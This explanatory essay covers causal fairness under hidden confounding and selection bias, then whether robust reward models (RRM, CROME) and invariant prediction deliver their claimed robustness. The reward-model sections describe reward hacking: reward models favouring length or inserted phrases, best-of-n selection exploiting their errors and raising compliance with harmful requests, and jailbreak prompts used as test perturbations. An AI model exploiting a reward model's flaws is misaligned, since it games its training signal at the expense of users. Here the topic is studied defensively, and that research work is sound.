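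The form of the equation matters too. If group membership lowers scores by twelve points for half of the applicants and has no effect on the other half, the average gap is still six points, but a six-point correction is wrong for every individual. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that assumptions of this kind are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same distribution. They still reject the weaker requirement that the attribute have zero average effect, because opposite effects on different people could cancel out.

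### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis replaces the assumption that there is no hidden common cause with a range of assumptions about how strong one might be. It goes back at least to the statistician Jerome Cornfield's work on smoking and lung cancer. The analyst assumes a hidden common cause of a given strength, recalculates the effect, and repeats this with stronger ones until the effect disappears. Experts can then judge whether a cause that strong is plausible.

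The calculation is simplest in a linear model. Suppose that, among applicants with the same recorded features, the chance of admission is

Y = τA + γH + noise

where τ is the effect of group membership and H is a hidden cause. If the average of H differs between the groups by δ, the admission rates differ by τ + γδ. An analyst who has no record of H attributes the whole difference to group membership and is wrong by γδ.

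Suppose group membership appears to change the chance of admission by 10 percentage points. H could be a reference from a former student that raises the chance of admission by 25 points, and 60% of one group and 20% of the other might have one. The error would then be 0.25 × (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.10, which is the whole apparent effect, so group membership would have no effect.

| Shift in the outcome (γ) | Difference between groups (δ) | Error (γδ) | Effect that remains |
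|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −0.10 |

Only the product matters, so a hidden cause that strongly affects admission is harmless if it is equally common in both groups. The calculation also assumes that group membership does not cause H. If applicants lack references because they belong to the group, H lies on a path from group to admission. The ten points are then a real effect through references, and the formula shows only that the direct effect is zero. The formula can't be used to determine which of these graphs is right.

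### Confounding between an applicant's features

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, extended this approach to counterfactual fairness. They trained a predictor on the residuals of Model A, which has no hidden common causes. The residuals are the parts of each feature that the model does not explain, and they play the role of U in the test example. They then fitted Model B to the same data. Model B has the same arrows, but its residuals have correlation p, as they would if a hidden cause affected two features.

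Counterfactual unfairness was measured by treating Model B as the truth. Each person's counterfactual features were generated from Model B and given to the predictor from Model A. The measure is the squared change in the prediction, averaged over all people. It is zero if Model A is right.

The researchers applied the method to the law school data, with a correlation between the residuals of college grades and test scores, and to a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service. The survey task was to predict health from satisfaction with job, manager and organisation, with race as the protected attribute. With three features, setting every allowed correlation to its maximum does not always give the worst case, and some combinations are impossible. For example, if one residual correlates at level p with each of two others that do not correlate with each other, p can't exceed about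 0.71. The researchers therefore used an optimiser to find the worst combination.

On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as the confounding level p moved away from zero, changed little between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again beyond that. The staff survey gave a similar curve. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that the first rise occurred because the model fit the data slightly poorly, and that numerical instability caused the last one. At every level of confounding, unfairness stayed below that of two ordinary predictors, one with access to race and one without.

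That comparison is weaker than it looks, because unfairness is measured differently on each side. For the ordinary predictors, "unfairness" is the average squared distance between their predictions and those of the predictor from Model A. A predictor could score high on this measure just because it uses more information about the outcome.

The flat middle of the curve may also have a simple explanation, which follows from the equations and is not a result in the paper. Take a linear version:

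- grades = 2A + first residual
- test = A + 0.5 × grades + second residual

Both residuals have variance one, and their correlation is 0.6. Raising A by one raises grades by 2 and the test score by 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. An analyst who ignores the correlation and regresses test scores on A and grades gets coefficients of −0.2 and 1.1 instead of the true 1 and 0.5. But the fitted equation still predicts that the test score rises by −0.2 + 1.1 × 2 = 2. The analyst's residual therefore stays the same when A changes, and a predictor trained on it is counterfactually fair. In this linear version, that holds however strong the confounding between features is.

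It does harm path-specific fairness. Suppose A's influence through grades is acceptable but its direct influence on the test score is not, so the predictor uses grades unchanged and the residual of the test score. If A rises by one while grades stay fixed, the true test score rises by 1, but the fitted equation predicts a fall of 0.2. The residual therefore rises by 1.2, which changes the prediction. Kilbertus and colleagues sketch how to apply their tools to path-specific fairness but report no experiments on it.

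Their analysis also omits hidden causes that link the protected attribute itself to a feature, as the region did in the test example. Such causes do break counterfactual fairness in a linear model.

### Bounds on direct, indirect and spurious effects

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023), in *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding*, allow for hidden common causes. They study three effects that together account for the difference in outcomes between groups. In the case of prison sentences, for example, race could be the protected attribute and criminal history a mediator, a variable on a path from race to sentence. The *direct effect* is how much the sentence would change if race changed but criminal history did not. The *indirect effect* is how much it would change if race stayed the same but criminal history became what it would have been under another race. The *spurious effect*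 is the part of the difference that comes from common causes of race and sentence, such as birthplace.

Hidden causes make these effects unidentifiable, so Schröder and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds. The gap between them depends on a sensitivity parameter Γ. In the simplest model of this kind, for a protected attribute with two values, Γ limits how far knowing the hidden cause could change the odds that a person belongs to one group. The odds don't change at all when Γ = 1, and can at most double or halve when Γ = 2. In the second case, someone with a 50% chance of belonging to the group, given the recorded features, could have a chance anywhere between 33% and 67% once the hidden cause is known.

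They then trained neural networks to predict well while keeping the worst case within these bounds below a chosen threshold. The table gives the bounds (ideally zero), averaged over five runs, for a synthetic dataset with a hidden cause behind the direct effect.

| What training aimed for | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Spurious effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | −0.02 to 0.01 |
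| Fairness, assuming no hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Fairness in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.00 |

Most of the improvement in the indirect effect came from ordinary fairness training. The worst-case method mainly reduced the direct effect, by about 0.05. This is about the same as the direct effect's standard deviation between runs of ordinary fairness training, so this table alone is modest evidence for the method. Because the data were synthetic, the researchers could also check the bounds against the true effects, and the bounds contained them whenever Γ was large enough.

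Nobody knows the true effects in real data. Schröder and colleagues used a survey of US prison inmates to predict sentences for drug offences. An ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the worst-case version predicted similar sentences for both groups. That is the hoped-for result, but a network could also produce it just by equalising the groups' averages.

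Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, drop the assumption that the analyst knows the graph. Their method starts with a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes, and keeps every graph that fits both the data and expert knowledge. It then draws many possible values of the fairness measure for each graph, pools them and reports an interval. They applied it to COMPAS, a score that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Changing race to African-American had a positive spurious effect on the score, while moving from young to old had a negative direct effect. A spurious effect does not travel along an arrow out of race, so deleting race from the inputs would not necessarily remove it.

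The search for graphs normally assumes faithfulness, so any problem with that assumption affects the interval. Pooling values across graphs can also make the interval exclude every value from the one correct graph. With 50 candidate graphs, for example, each contributes 2% of the values, and a 95% interval cuts off 2.5% at each end. Reporting a separate interval for each graph would avoid this exclusion.

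### Who enters the dataset

The survey behind the sentencing experiment includes only people in prison, and whether someone goes to prison may depend on both race and criminal history. Most fairness datasets have a similar selection problem. In *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022) show that such selection can invalidate the counterfactuals even if the graph is right for the whole population.

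The usual models imply *ignorability*, meaning that the features people would have had in a given group are independent of the group they are actually in. This holds in a randomised trial, where a coin flip decides who gets the drug. In the law school data, it would mean that the men who applied, had they been born female, would have looked just like the women who applied, and would all still have gone to college, taken the admission test and applied. Fawkes and colleagues point out that this would have been implausible in the 1950s, when many women had poor access to higher education.

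A hypothetical example shows how the error arises. Suppose half of all men and half of all women are well prepared for law school, and that sex has no effect on preparation. Of the well prepared, 40% apply, whatever their sex. Of the others, 20% of the men apply but only 5% of the women do, because people discourage the women from applying. As a result, 67% of male applicants and 89% of female applicants are well prepared.

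An analyst with data only on applicants would conclude that being female improves preparation. A predictor based on residuals would correct for this supposed advantage. If preparation is coded as 1 or 0, a well-prepared man gets a residual of 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, while an equally well-prepared woman gets 1 − 0.89 = 0.11. The correction meant to make the predictor fair therefore penalises women for having been discouraged. Fawkes and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an applicant who succeeded despite a severe disability is rated no better than an average applicant without one.

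They prove that the usual models can capture the right counterfactuals only if changing people's sex would multiply their chance of entering the dataset by the same factor, whatever their features. In the invented example, the factor is 1 for the well prepared and 4 for everyone else. The condition holds if the dataset covers the whole population or is a random sample of it. Otherwise, the influences on selection would have to balance exactly, which violates faithfulness. Here, an analyst who assumes faithfulness has to reject the fairness model.

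The condition can sometimes be tested, although passing the test would not show that a model is right. Adult, a widely used dataset of incomes from the US census, contains so many more men than women that a woman's overall chance of inclusion is about 48% of a man's. If the same factor applied to every woman, no woman's chance could exceed 48%, because no man's chance can exceed 100%. But Adult includes every census respondent who meets fixed criteria, such as working more than zero hours and earning over $100 a year, so a woman who meets them is certain to be included. Therefore, no model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals for sex in Adult.

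Fawkes and colleagues prove that a predictor which is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity in the dataset, so its predictions have the same distribution in each group. They argue that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, this statistical property is often all the method achieves. Path-specific fairness is also affected, because separating the paths usually requires independent noise, and two well-known papers on it used the Adult dataset.

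In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) found selection bias in 85% of the benchmark datasets they examined, excluding those with no real decision attached. They also calculated how far selection bias and label errors could distort common fairness measures. For a predictor trained on Adult to satisfy equalised odds, worst-case unfairness could reach its maximum possible value with wrong labels for 5% of people and another 5% missing from the data. Demographic parity was the most robust measure. It does not depend on the recorded outcome, so errors in that outcome can't distort it.

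Analysts can bound causal measures too. Suppose the dataset omits 5% of the relevant population, and switching group would not change the prediction for anyone in the dataset. Switching group would then change the prediction for between 0% and 5% of the whole population. If the dataset covers only a fifth of the population, the upper bound rises to 80%. Even these bounds assume that the analyst has the right counterfactuals for the people in the dataset.

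### Whether race or sex can be changed on its own

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the counterfactual itself, whereas the problems so far concern the size of an effect or who is in the data. She argues that race is a social category, partly made up of the differences in treatment and opportunity that a causal graph represents as its effects. To draw an arrow from race to neighbourhood, we have to treat the two as separate, so that race could change while the rest of a person's background stayed fixed. If living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it means to be Black in the United States, race can't change in this way. Sensitivity analysis can't resolve this objection, because it only bounds the size of an effect, and the objection is that the effect isn't well defined.

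Fawkes and colleagues list *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) among the works that raise such doubts. They add that treating race as a simple biological trait does not make the usual models valid. A child's race correlates with family income, education and neighbourhood from birth, so ignorability fails even without selection. Including the parents' race in the graph does not solve this, because the same problem then arises for the parents.

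Kusner and colleagues consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, an intervention on race is shorthand for a combination of more specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, researchers can randomise the names on job applications, which changes the race that an employer perceives. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, also notes that descriptions of discrimination often refer to "perceived" group membership. This reply works well for the direct effect of a name on an employer, but less well for the influence of race on twenty years of schooling, the subject of the law school model.

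Drago Plečko and Elias Bareinboim defend causal fairness with a more flexible graph. As Schröder and colleagues describe their framework, it allows the protected attribute to have common causes with other variables and counts their influence as a spurious effect. Family income can then correlate with race without being an effect of it. This solves the problem about the child's background but does not answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, since the analyst still has to decide which factors are part of race and which are common causes. *The Fragility of Fairness* suggests avoiding that decision by using group membership only to select which graph applies. The arrows from the attribute then represent statistical differences between groups, and the analysis no longer includes counterfactuals about changing a person's race.

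### Rules that leave everyone worse off

Another objection is that, even if we accept the counterfactuals, following a causal fairness rule can lead to worse decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and Their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove that policies satisfying common causal definitions of fairness are almost always worse than some available alternative for every stakeholder whose preferences fall within a broad class. In college admissions, this class includes anyone who values both academic preparation and diversity, or values one and is indifferent to the other. Under one form of path-specific fairness, the college would have to admit all applicants with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

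Suppose two groups of 100 applicants compete for 20 places. In each group, half the applicants have a 90% chance of graduating and the other half have a 50% chance. A lottery that admits ten from each group satisfies the causal rule, and an average of 20 × 0.7 = 14 of those admitted would graduate. Admitting ten of the stronger applicants from each group would give an average of 18 graduates and the same diversity. But the rule forbids this policy because some of the stronger applicants would have been among the weaker ones had they grown up in the other group.

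"Almost always" has the same meaning here as in the usual defence of faithfulness, so real institutions might still be exceptions. The theorem also concerns rules that require an effect of exactly zero, whereas Schröder and colleagues note that practitioners usually require effects to stay below a threshold. They add that causal definitions can exempt paths that serve a business necessity. If the college exempts academic preparation, it may admit the stronger applicants. A threshold may still exclude policies that everyone prefers, but the institution can calculate how much the threshold worsens outcomes and change it.

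Plečko and Bareinboim's framework can also be used to audit an existing disparity by dividing it into direct, indirect and spurious parts, which correspond to legal categories such as disparate treatment and disparate impact. The theorem does not apply to audits, because measuring an effect does not commit anyone to a policy. Kusner and colleagues suggest another reply, that a policy with drawbacks today may reduce discrimination in the long run. Lending fairly to women who own businesses could increase the number of successful ones and so change how customers treat them. They present this as a possibility that causal models could help assess.

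### Claims with a stated limit on confounding

Even weak confounding rules out an exact guarantee of fairness. If a hidden cause could shift an estimate by up to 0.10, an apparent effect of zero shows only that the true effect is between −0.10 and 0.10. A developer can still claim that unfairness is below a stated amount if hidden causes are no stronger than a stated limit and the rest of the graph is right. Evidence of discrimination can be more robust, because under the same 0.10 limit an apparent effect of 0.30 would still mean a true effect of at least 0.20.

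The data do not determine the limit Γ, but analysts can use recorded features for comparison, as both *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) and Schröder and colleagues recommend. Suppose that leaving out parental education, the most influential recorded feature, would change the estimate by 0.04. A hidden cause would then have to be two and a half times as influential to account for all of an apparent effect of 0.10. An analyst with no view about the limit can raise Γ until the bounds include zero and report that value.

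Narrow bounds can also be a sign of overly strong assumptions. *The Fragility of Fairness* analyses the COMPAS data, which record whether people were convicted of a new offence, not whether they committed one. Assuming that nobody is wrongly convicted, the paper calculates bounds on the false negative rate, the share of reoffenders whom a predictor wrongly labels as low-risk. Deleting a single arrow from the causal graph, the one from features other than race to conviction, shrank the bounds to a single number, however many offences went unrecorded. But deleting that arrow means assuming that two reoffenders of the same race are equally likely to be convicted wherever they live and however closely the police watch them. The paper therefore advises analysts to calculate the bounds with as few assumptions as possible before adding any that narrow them.

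## Whether benchmark gains are evidence for the graph

Papers that derive a training method from a causal graph usually also report benchmark scores. A higher score supports the graph only to the extent that other features of the method would not have produced the gain anyway. For example, the training set that a graph suggests may also be larger, harder or better balanced than the original, and any of these differences could raise the score even if the graph were wrong.

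### RRM's results

Liu and colleagues trained their robust reward model with borrowed responses and compared it to an ordinary one trained on the original pairs. The table gives the share of RewardBench response pairs for which each model picked the better response.

| RewardBench category | Ordinary model | Robust model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.77% | 96.51% | −1.26 |
| Chat Hard | 51.54% | 65.57% | +14.03 |
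| Safety | 78.54% | 83.90% | +5.36 |
| Reasoning | 94.58% | 90.62% | −3.96 |
| Average | 80.61% | 84.15% | +3.54 |

Nearly all of the average gain comes from Chat Hard, because the changes in the other three categories almost cancel. Liu and colleagues suggest that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding. That could explain why the reasoning score didn't improve, but not why it fell by four points.

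They also used each reward model to train a language model by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the responses the reward model ranks best more probable and those it ranks worst less probable. The win rates in the next table come from the AlpacaEval benchmark, with Dubois and colleagues' length correction. MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten.

| Reward model used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
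|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 | 7.27 |
| ODIN | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 | 8.39 |
| Robust | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 | 8.31 |
| Robust, without tied pairs | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 | 8.44 |

The length-controlled win rate rose by 19 points, while the uncorrected win rate rose by only two. Most of the improvement therefore comes from winning about as often with much shorter responses.

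Removing the tied pairs from the training data made almost no difference. The win rate changed by 0.76 points, which could easily be chance, because a win rate near 50% on 805 instructions has a standard error of nearly two points. The MT-Bench score was slightly higher without the ties.

This result bears on the derivation from R1, the independence that motivated keeping a pair of responses and changing the prompt. Each prompt gets fourteen new pairs, but only two of them, both ties, put a rater's original pair under a new prompt. The mixed pairs combine responses from different examples, and because the 700,000 examples are shuffled randomly, the same combination almost never appears under a second prompt. Leaving out the ties therefore removed nearly everything R1 had contributed, and the results stayed the same. One would expect this if R1 holds with or without an arrow from A to C, although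 the filter may also have left few ties to remove. The ablation does not test R2, which motivated the mixed pairs.

Another experiment tests the claim about artifacts more directly. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a random tenth of the winning responses and trained both reward models on the altered data. They then sampled 8 or 64 responses to each AlpacaEval prompt, added the phrase to between 5% and 50% of them at random, and used each reward model to select the best. Since the phrase was unrelated to quality in this test, any preference for it had to be a bias. The robust model selected responses with the phrase less often, and a variant with bold type and an emoji gave a similar result.

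The experiment shows that the robust model is less biased, but it doesn't support the graph. As in the sycophancy test with "Yes, you are right.", the label causes the artifact in these data, which does not fit the graph. Simple counting also predicts the outcome. When only one response in an original pair has the phrase, that response always wins. Across all fifteen pairs for a prompt, before filtering, the response with the phrase wins only about 53% of the time (counting a tie as half a win), because borrowed responses with the phrase lose to on-topic ones without it.

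### CROME's results

In June 2025, Srivastava and colleagues described their method, CROME, as "grounded in" an explicit causal model. In the version published at ICLR 2026, they call it "inspired by" one. They describe the graph as conceptual, because a language model supplies the attributes the method uses, and they leave formal guarantees of invariance to future work.

For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should affect the quality of an answer, then rewrites answers by changing one attribute at a time. The causal augmentations pair each rewrite with its original. A degraded copy of a good answer should lose to the original, and an improved copy of a bad answer should win. The neutral augmentations are pairs of off-topic answers labeled as ties, as in *RRM*. A filter like the one in *RRM* removes the new pairs that are easy for an ordinary reward model.

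One example in the paper is a request for a table of two causes of global warming. Gemini improved the rejected answer once for accuracy and once for conciseness. Conciseness is therefore a causal attribute here, although Srivastava and colleagues give length as an example of a spurious one. The graph doesn't determine which attributes are causal and which are spurious, so that classification has to come from the language model.

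All three reward models in the table were trained on UltraFeedback, one of the eight datasets in the original *RRM* mixture. reWordBench applies its meaning-preserving changes to RewardBench questions.

| Test | Ordinary | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out UltraFeedback pairs | 74.55% | 75.20% | 74.02% |
| RewardBench, average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% |
| RewardBench, safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% |
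| RewardBench, reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% |
| reWordBench, average | 59.97% | 64.68% | 72.71% |
| RewardBench pairs whose correct answer is at least 100 tokens shorter | 63.54% | 67.74% | 83.24% |

CROME did slightly worse on the kind of data it was trained on and much better elsewhere. A model that relied less on the quirks of UltraFeedback would show this pattern, but so would a model that had learned something new from Gemini's rewrites. The last row is similarly ambiguous. Many correct answers to harmful requests are brief refusals, so better judgement about safety would raise that score even if length still affected the model's judgements as much as before.

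The gains are also uneven. On RewardBench 2, a newer test, CROME had the best overall score, but its accuracy on mathematics was 61.75%, below both RRM (66.12%) and the ordinary model (63.93%). On reWordBench, it beat RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but three kinds of jailbreak prompt, which disguise harmful requests, account for more than half of its average lead. With irrelevant code appended to the text, CROME scored 31 points below RRM. CROME does better than RRM on ordinary reasoning questions, so the added code must have changed many of its rankings. An invariant reward model would ignore such code, and a high average over the other changes can't make up for failing to do so.

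The neutral augmentations did not clearly help with robustness either. With causal augmentations alone, CROME led RRM by 3.5 points on RewardBench, the general test, and by 9.2 on reWordBench, the robustness test. Adding off-topic ties raised the RewardBench lead to 5.4 points but lowered the reWordBench lead to 8.1.

### Other explanations for the gains

The simplest alternative explanation for the gains is more data. The *RRM* augmentation more than tripled the training data, whereas the ordinary model had only the original pairs. Srivastava and colleagues tested this by giving RRM 50% more preference data. Its RewardBench average rose only from 82.53% to 82.55%, while CROME trained on a third less data still scored 85.95%. Data quantity alone therefore doesn't explain CROME's lead.

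The filters also make the added pairs harder, and focusing training on a model's mistakes is a common way to improve it, with or without a causal graph. The budget test added standard preference pairs, so it does not rule out the possibility that the harder pairs produced the gains. A suitable control would apply the same filters to a large pool of ordinary pairs.

Balanced lengths probably explain much of the improvement on AlpacaEval. ODIN targets only length, yet it achieved 15 of the robust model's 19-point gain in length-controlled win rate. Removing other artifacts could account for at most the remaining four points and the higher uncorrected win rate. That balance also depends on the data. When Srivastava and colleagues repeated the DPO comparison with models trained on UltraFeedback, RRM raised the length-controlled win rate only from 52.4% to 56.2%, and the average response became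 longer instead of shorter.

The improvement in Chat Hard has a more specific explanation. In many of its pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other answers a similar but different one. Training on mixed pairs, where the on-topic response always wins, is direct practice at telling these apart. When Srivastava and colleagues retrained RRM on UltraFeedback, the Chat Hard score rose again by about seven points, while the changes in safety and reasoning both reversed direction. The most repeatable gain is therefore the one that practice in judging relevance would produce.

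CROME also benefits from what Gemini knows. Srivastava and colleagues point out that CROME outscored Gemini as a judge on RewardBench, 87.9% to 85.0%. This shows that CROME does more than copy Gemini's verdicts. But a model can write useful examples of better and worse answers without being an equally good judge, so Gemini's knowledge could still be the source of the gain.

Two other comparisons suggest it is at least part of the source. CROME led RRM by only 3.2 points on reWordBench when a weaker model, Gemma 3 27B, wrote the augmentations. When Srivastava and colleagues replaced UltraFeedback with 20,000 questions from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset, CROME led by 1.9 points on reWordBench and about 1.8 on RewardBench. The rewrites seem to add less when the original data are good.

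Another ablation replaced Gemini's list with five attributes that are often spurious, including emoji and length, and performance fell considerably, so the choice of attributes clearly matters. But anyone with a sensible list of what makes an answer good would predict this result, with or without a graph.

### What invariant prediction guarantees

Researchers have tested causal methods for longer in domain generalisation, where a model trained on data from some environments has to work in a new one. The field's theoretical guarantees are explicit.

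Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It assumes that the environments differ through interventions on variables other than the target Y, and that Y depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere. The method searches for sets of features whose relation to Y is the same in every environment. Under these assumptions, the predictor f that correctly describes how Y depends on its direct causes has parameters

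θ_causal = argmin_θ max_Q E_Q[loss(Y, f_θ(X))]

where Q ranges over all the distributions that interventions on the features could produce. In other words, no other predictor of this form has a smaller worst-case error. The guarantee requires the dataset to record every direct cause of Y, and the new environment to differ from the old ones only through such interventions.

A small example, adapted from Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, shows what this promise is worth. Let

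y = x + s·r + noise

where x, r and the noise are independent with variance one. The effect of x is stable, but s can change between environments and equals 1 in training. A model that uses both features learns to predict x + r, and its mean squared error in a new environment is 1 + (s − 1)². A model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s².

| s in the new environment | Error using both features | Error using only x |
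|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 | 5 | 2 |

The cautious model wins only after r has lost more than half of its original association with y. If s can be anywhere between −1 and 1, however, its worst error is 2 instead of 5. (Machlanski and colleagues call r non-causal, but their equation calculates y from r, so r is better described as an unstable feature.)

Invariant causal prediction chooses among recorded features, which is little use with images or text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Martin Arjovsky and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposed a method, IRM, that learns a representation of the input such that a single classifier using it is optimal in every training environment. In practice, training minimises the average error plus a penalty that grows when adjusting the classifier could reduce the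 error in any single environment.

### When invariant risk minimisation fails

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses IRM in a model with invariant hidden features, which relate to the label in the same way in every environment, and environmental ones, whose relation to the label varies between environments. The paper assumes unlimited data from every training environment, so any failure would be due to the method. When the observed input is a linear function of the hidden features, IRM finds the best invariant predictor if there are more training environments than environmental features, and otherwise relies on environmental features.

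Suppose a classifier has to tell cows from camels, and the environmental features are the amounts of grass and cloud in a photo. In one country, grass favours cows with strength 1 and cloud with strength 3. In another, the strengths are swapped. The noise is the same in both. The sum of the two features favours cows with strength 4 in both countries, so it looks invariant and satisfies IRM's condition. In a third country, where cows live in dry, sunny places, a classifier that relied on this sum would usually be wrong. A third training environment could have exposed the problem, but photos have far more than two background features.

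The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimise IRM's objective and behave almost exactly like the best invariant predictor on the training environments, yet behave like an ordinary model in environments that are different enough. Its accuracy is close to zero if the environmental correlations reverse. On a benchmark whose test environments resemble the training ones, this predictor and an invariant one would score almost the same.

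*Invariant Risk Minimization* states that its general linear guarantee needs a number of environments proportional to the number of parameters in the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a non-linear guarantee, but they reported that two environments were often enough in experiments. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found that the practical version of the method can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then generalise worse than ordinary training.

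### Tests on new domains

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) was an early large comparison by two of IRM's four inventors. They trained 45,900 networks to test nine algorithms, including IRM, on seven image datasets. Carefully tuned ordinary training did as well as any of the specialised methods, and on four of the datasets it beat the best published averages by 0.8 to 2 points.

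Their explanation for the earlier, more encouraging results applies to reward models too. The earlier papers used different networks, data augmentation and ways of choosing settings, so readers could easily credit an algorithm with an improvement that came from better tuning. Some papers didn't report how they chose their settings and may have used the test data to choose them.

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested the idea behind such algorithms more directly. They used existing research to sort the features in 16 prediction tasks, in areas such as health, employment and voting, by their causal relation to the target. In the task of predicting diabetes, they classed education and former smoking as causal. They classed obesity as "arguably causal", since diabetes treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as anti-causal,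 because diabetes raises the risk of it.

Models trained on all the features had the best accuracy in new domains on all 16 tasks, within statistical error. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four other causal methods never beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. The causal models often had little information to use. They had only five of the 7,491 features for predicting deaths in hospital, and in seven tasks they mostly predicted the more common outcome.

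Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the theory but show that its assumptions rarely hold in such data. They also question whether causal effects are stable. For example, smaller classes improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

Machlanski and colleagues reply that many of the features labelled causal were among the least stable. In the income task, the relation of birthplace and race to income changed considerably between domains, while many non-causal features kept nearly the same relation to the target. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden common causes, and in either case the guarantee doesn't apply. They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking that the features were stable before using them. But developers can't check stability in a domain they have no data from yet. They often have only expert judgement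 to rely on, and Nastl and Hardt tested how well it works.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, also blame hidden common causes. If the distribution of such a cause changes between environments, the relation between features and target changes too, even if every causal mechanism stays the same. In their simulation, Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data finds that Y falls as X rises. IRM also gets the direction wrong. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment to the regression corrects the direction, and adding a proxy for the hidden variable improves the predictions further. They argue that under such shifts a model has to learn relations specific to each environment, which is the opposite of IRM's aim.

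The ICLR 2026 version of *When Shifts Happen* reports accuracy in new domains for several methods. XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, reached 69.9% with causal features, 76.7% with arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all features. IRM also did best with all features, but reached only 64.9%. An ordinary neural network, however, did slightly better with the arguably causal features (73.8%) than with all of them (73.3%).

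### Average shifts and worst cases

Defenders of invariant prediction can object that most of these tests measure the wrong thing. Rosenfeld and colleagues, although critical of IRM, stress that it aims to minimise the worst-case error, and that ordinary training already minimises the average error. In the example with x and r, a model that uses both features would always score better on a benchmark containing only environments with s above 0.5, but the guarantee for the other model would still be true.

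Natural benchmarks may well be of this kind. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in six of their seven datasets, the domain changes how the images look but probably not how they relate to labels. In simulations, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features outperformed others only after a strong shift. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) gives some direct support for the objection. Its causally motivated method performed about as well as its competitors on average across domains, but had the highest accuracy in the worst domain.

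This defence dismisses average results as evidence against a worst-case guarantee, so it must also dismiss them as evidence for the guarantee, and the headline results for *RRM* and CROME are mostly averages. The defence also leaves the guarantee with little evidence from real data, which is why Nastl and Hardt put the burden on the guarantee's proponents to find real datasets where causal methods perform better.

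The worst case matters in practice for reward models because RLHF exploits their errors. Choosing the highest-scoring of several sampled responses does the same on a smaller scale, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. In the *RRM* experiments, going from 8 candidates to 64 raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.7 points with the ordinary reward model and by 15.1 with the robust one. Without the length correction, the gains were 7.5 and 9.8 points. This is better evidence of robustness than a RewardBench average, although much of the robust model's advantage again depends on the length correction.

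Srivastava and colleagues ran a similar test with harmful requests, measuring how often the chosen response complied. With the ordinary reward model, the rate rose from 32.8% with two candidates to 42.1% with 32. With CROME, it rose from 32.2% to 39.4%, so choosing from more candidates still led to more harmful responses, though the increase was smaller.

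## What interventions can establish

A developer can test whether length affects a reward model's scores by lengthening a response and scoring it again. A benchmark score doesn't show why the model ranks one response above another. The test requires no graph of how the training data arose, because a reward model computes its score from the text alone. If two versions of a response differ only in length, no hidden trait of the raters and no selection rule can explain a difference between their scores. The developer doesn't need to assume faithfulness either, because the test measures the effect of length instead of inferring it from a pattern of independences. The developer does have to assume that the edit changed only length.

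### Rewriting a response twice

The assumption that an intervention changes only its target usually fails. A language model told to lengthen a response and change nothing else will often fix typos and tidy the formatting too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to correct for such side effects.

Let W be 1 if a response is long and 0 if it is short, and let R be the reward model's score. The quantity of interest is the average effect of length on the score,

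E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

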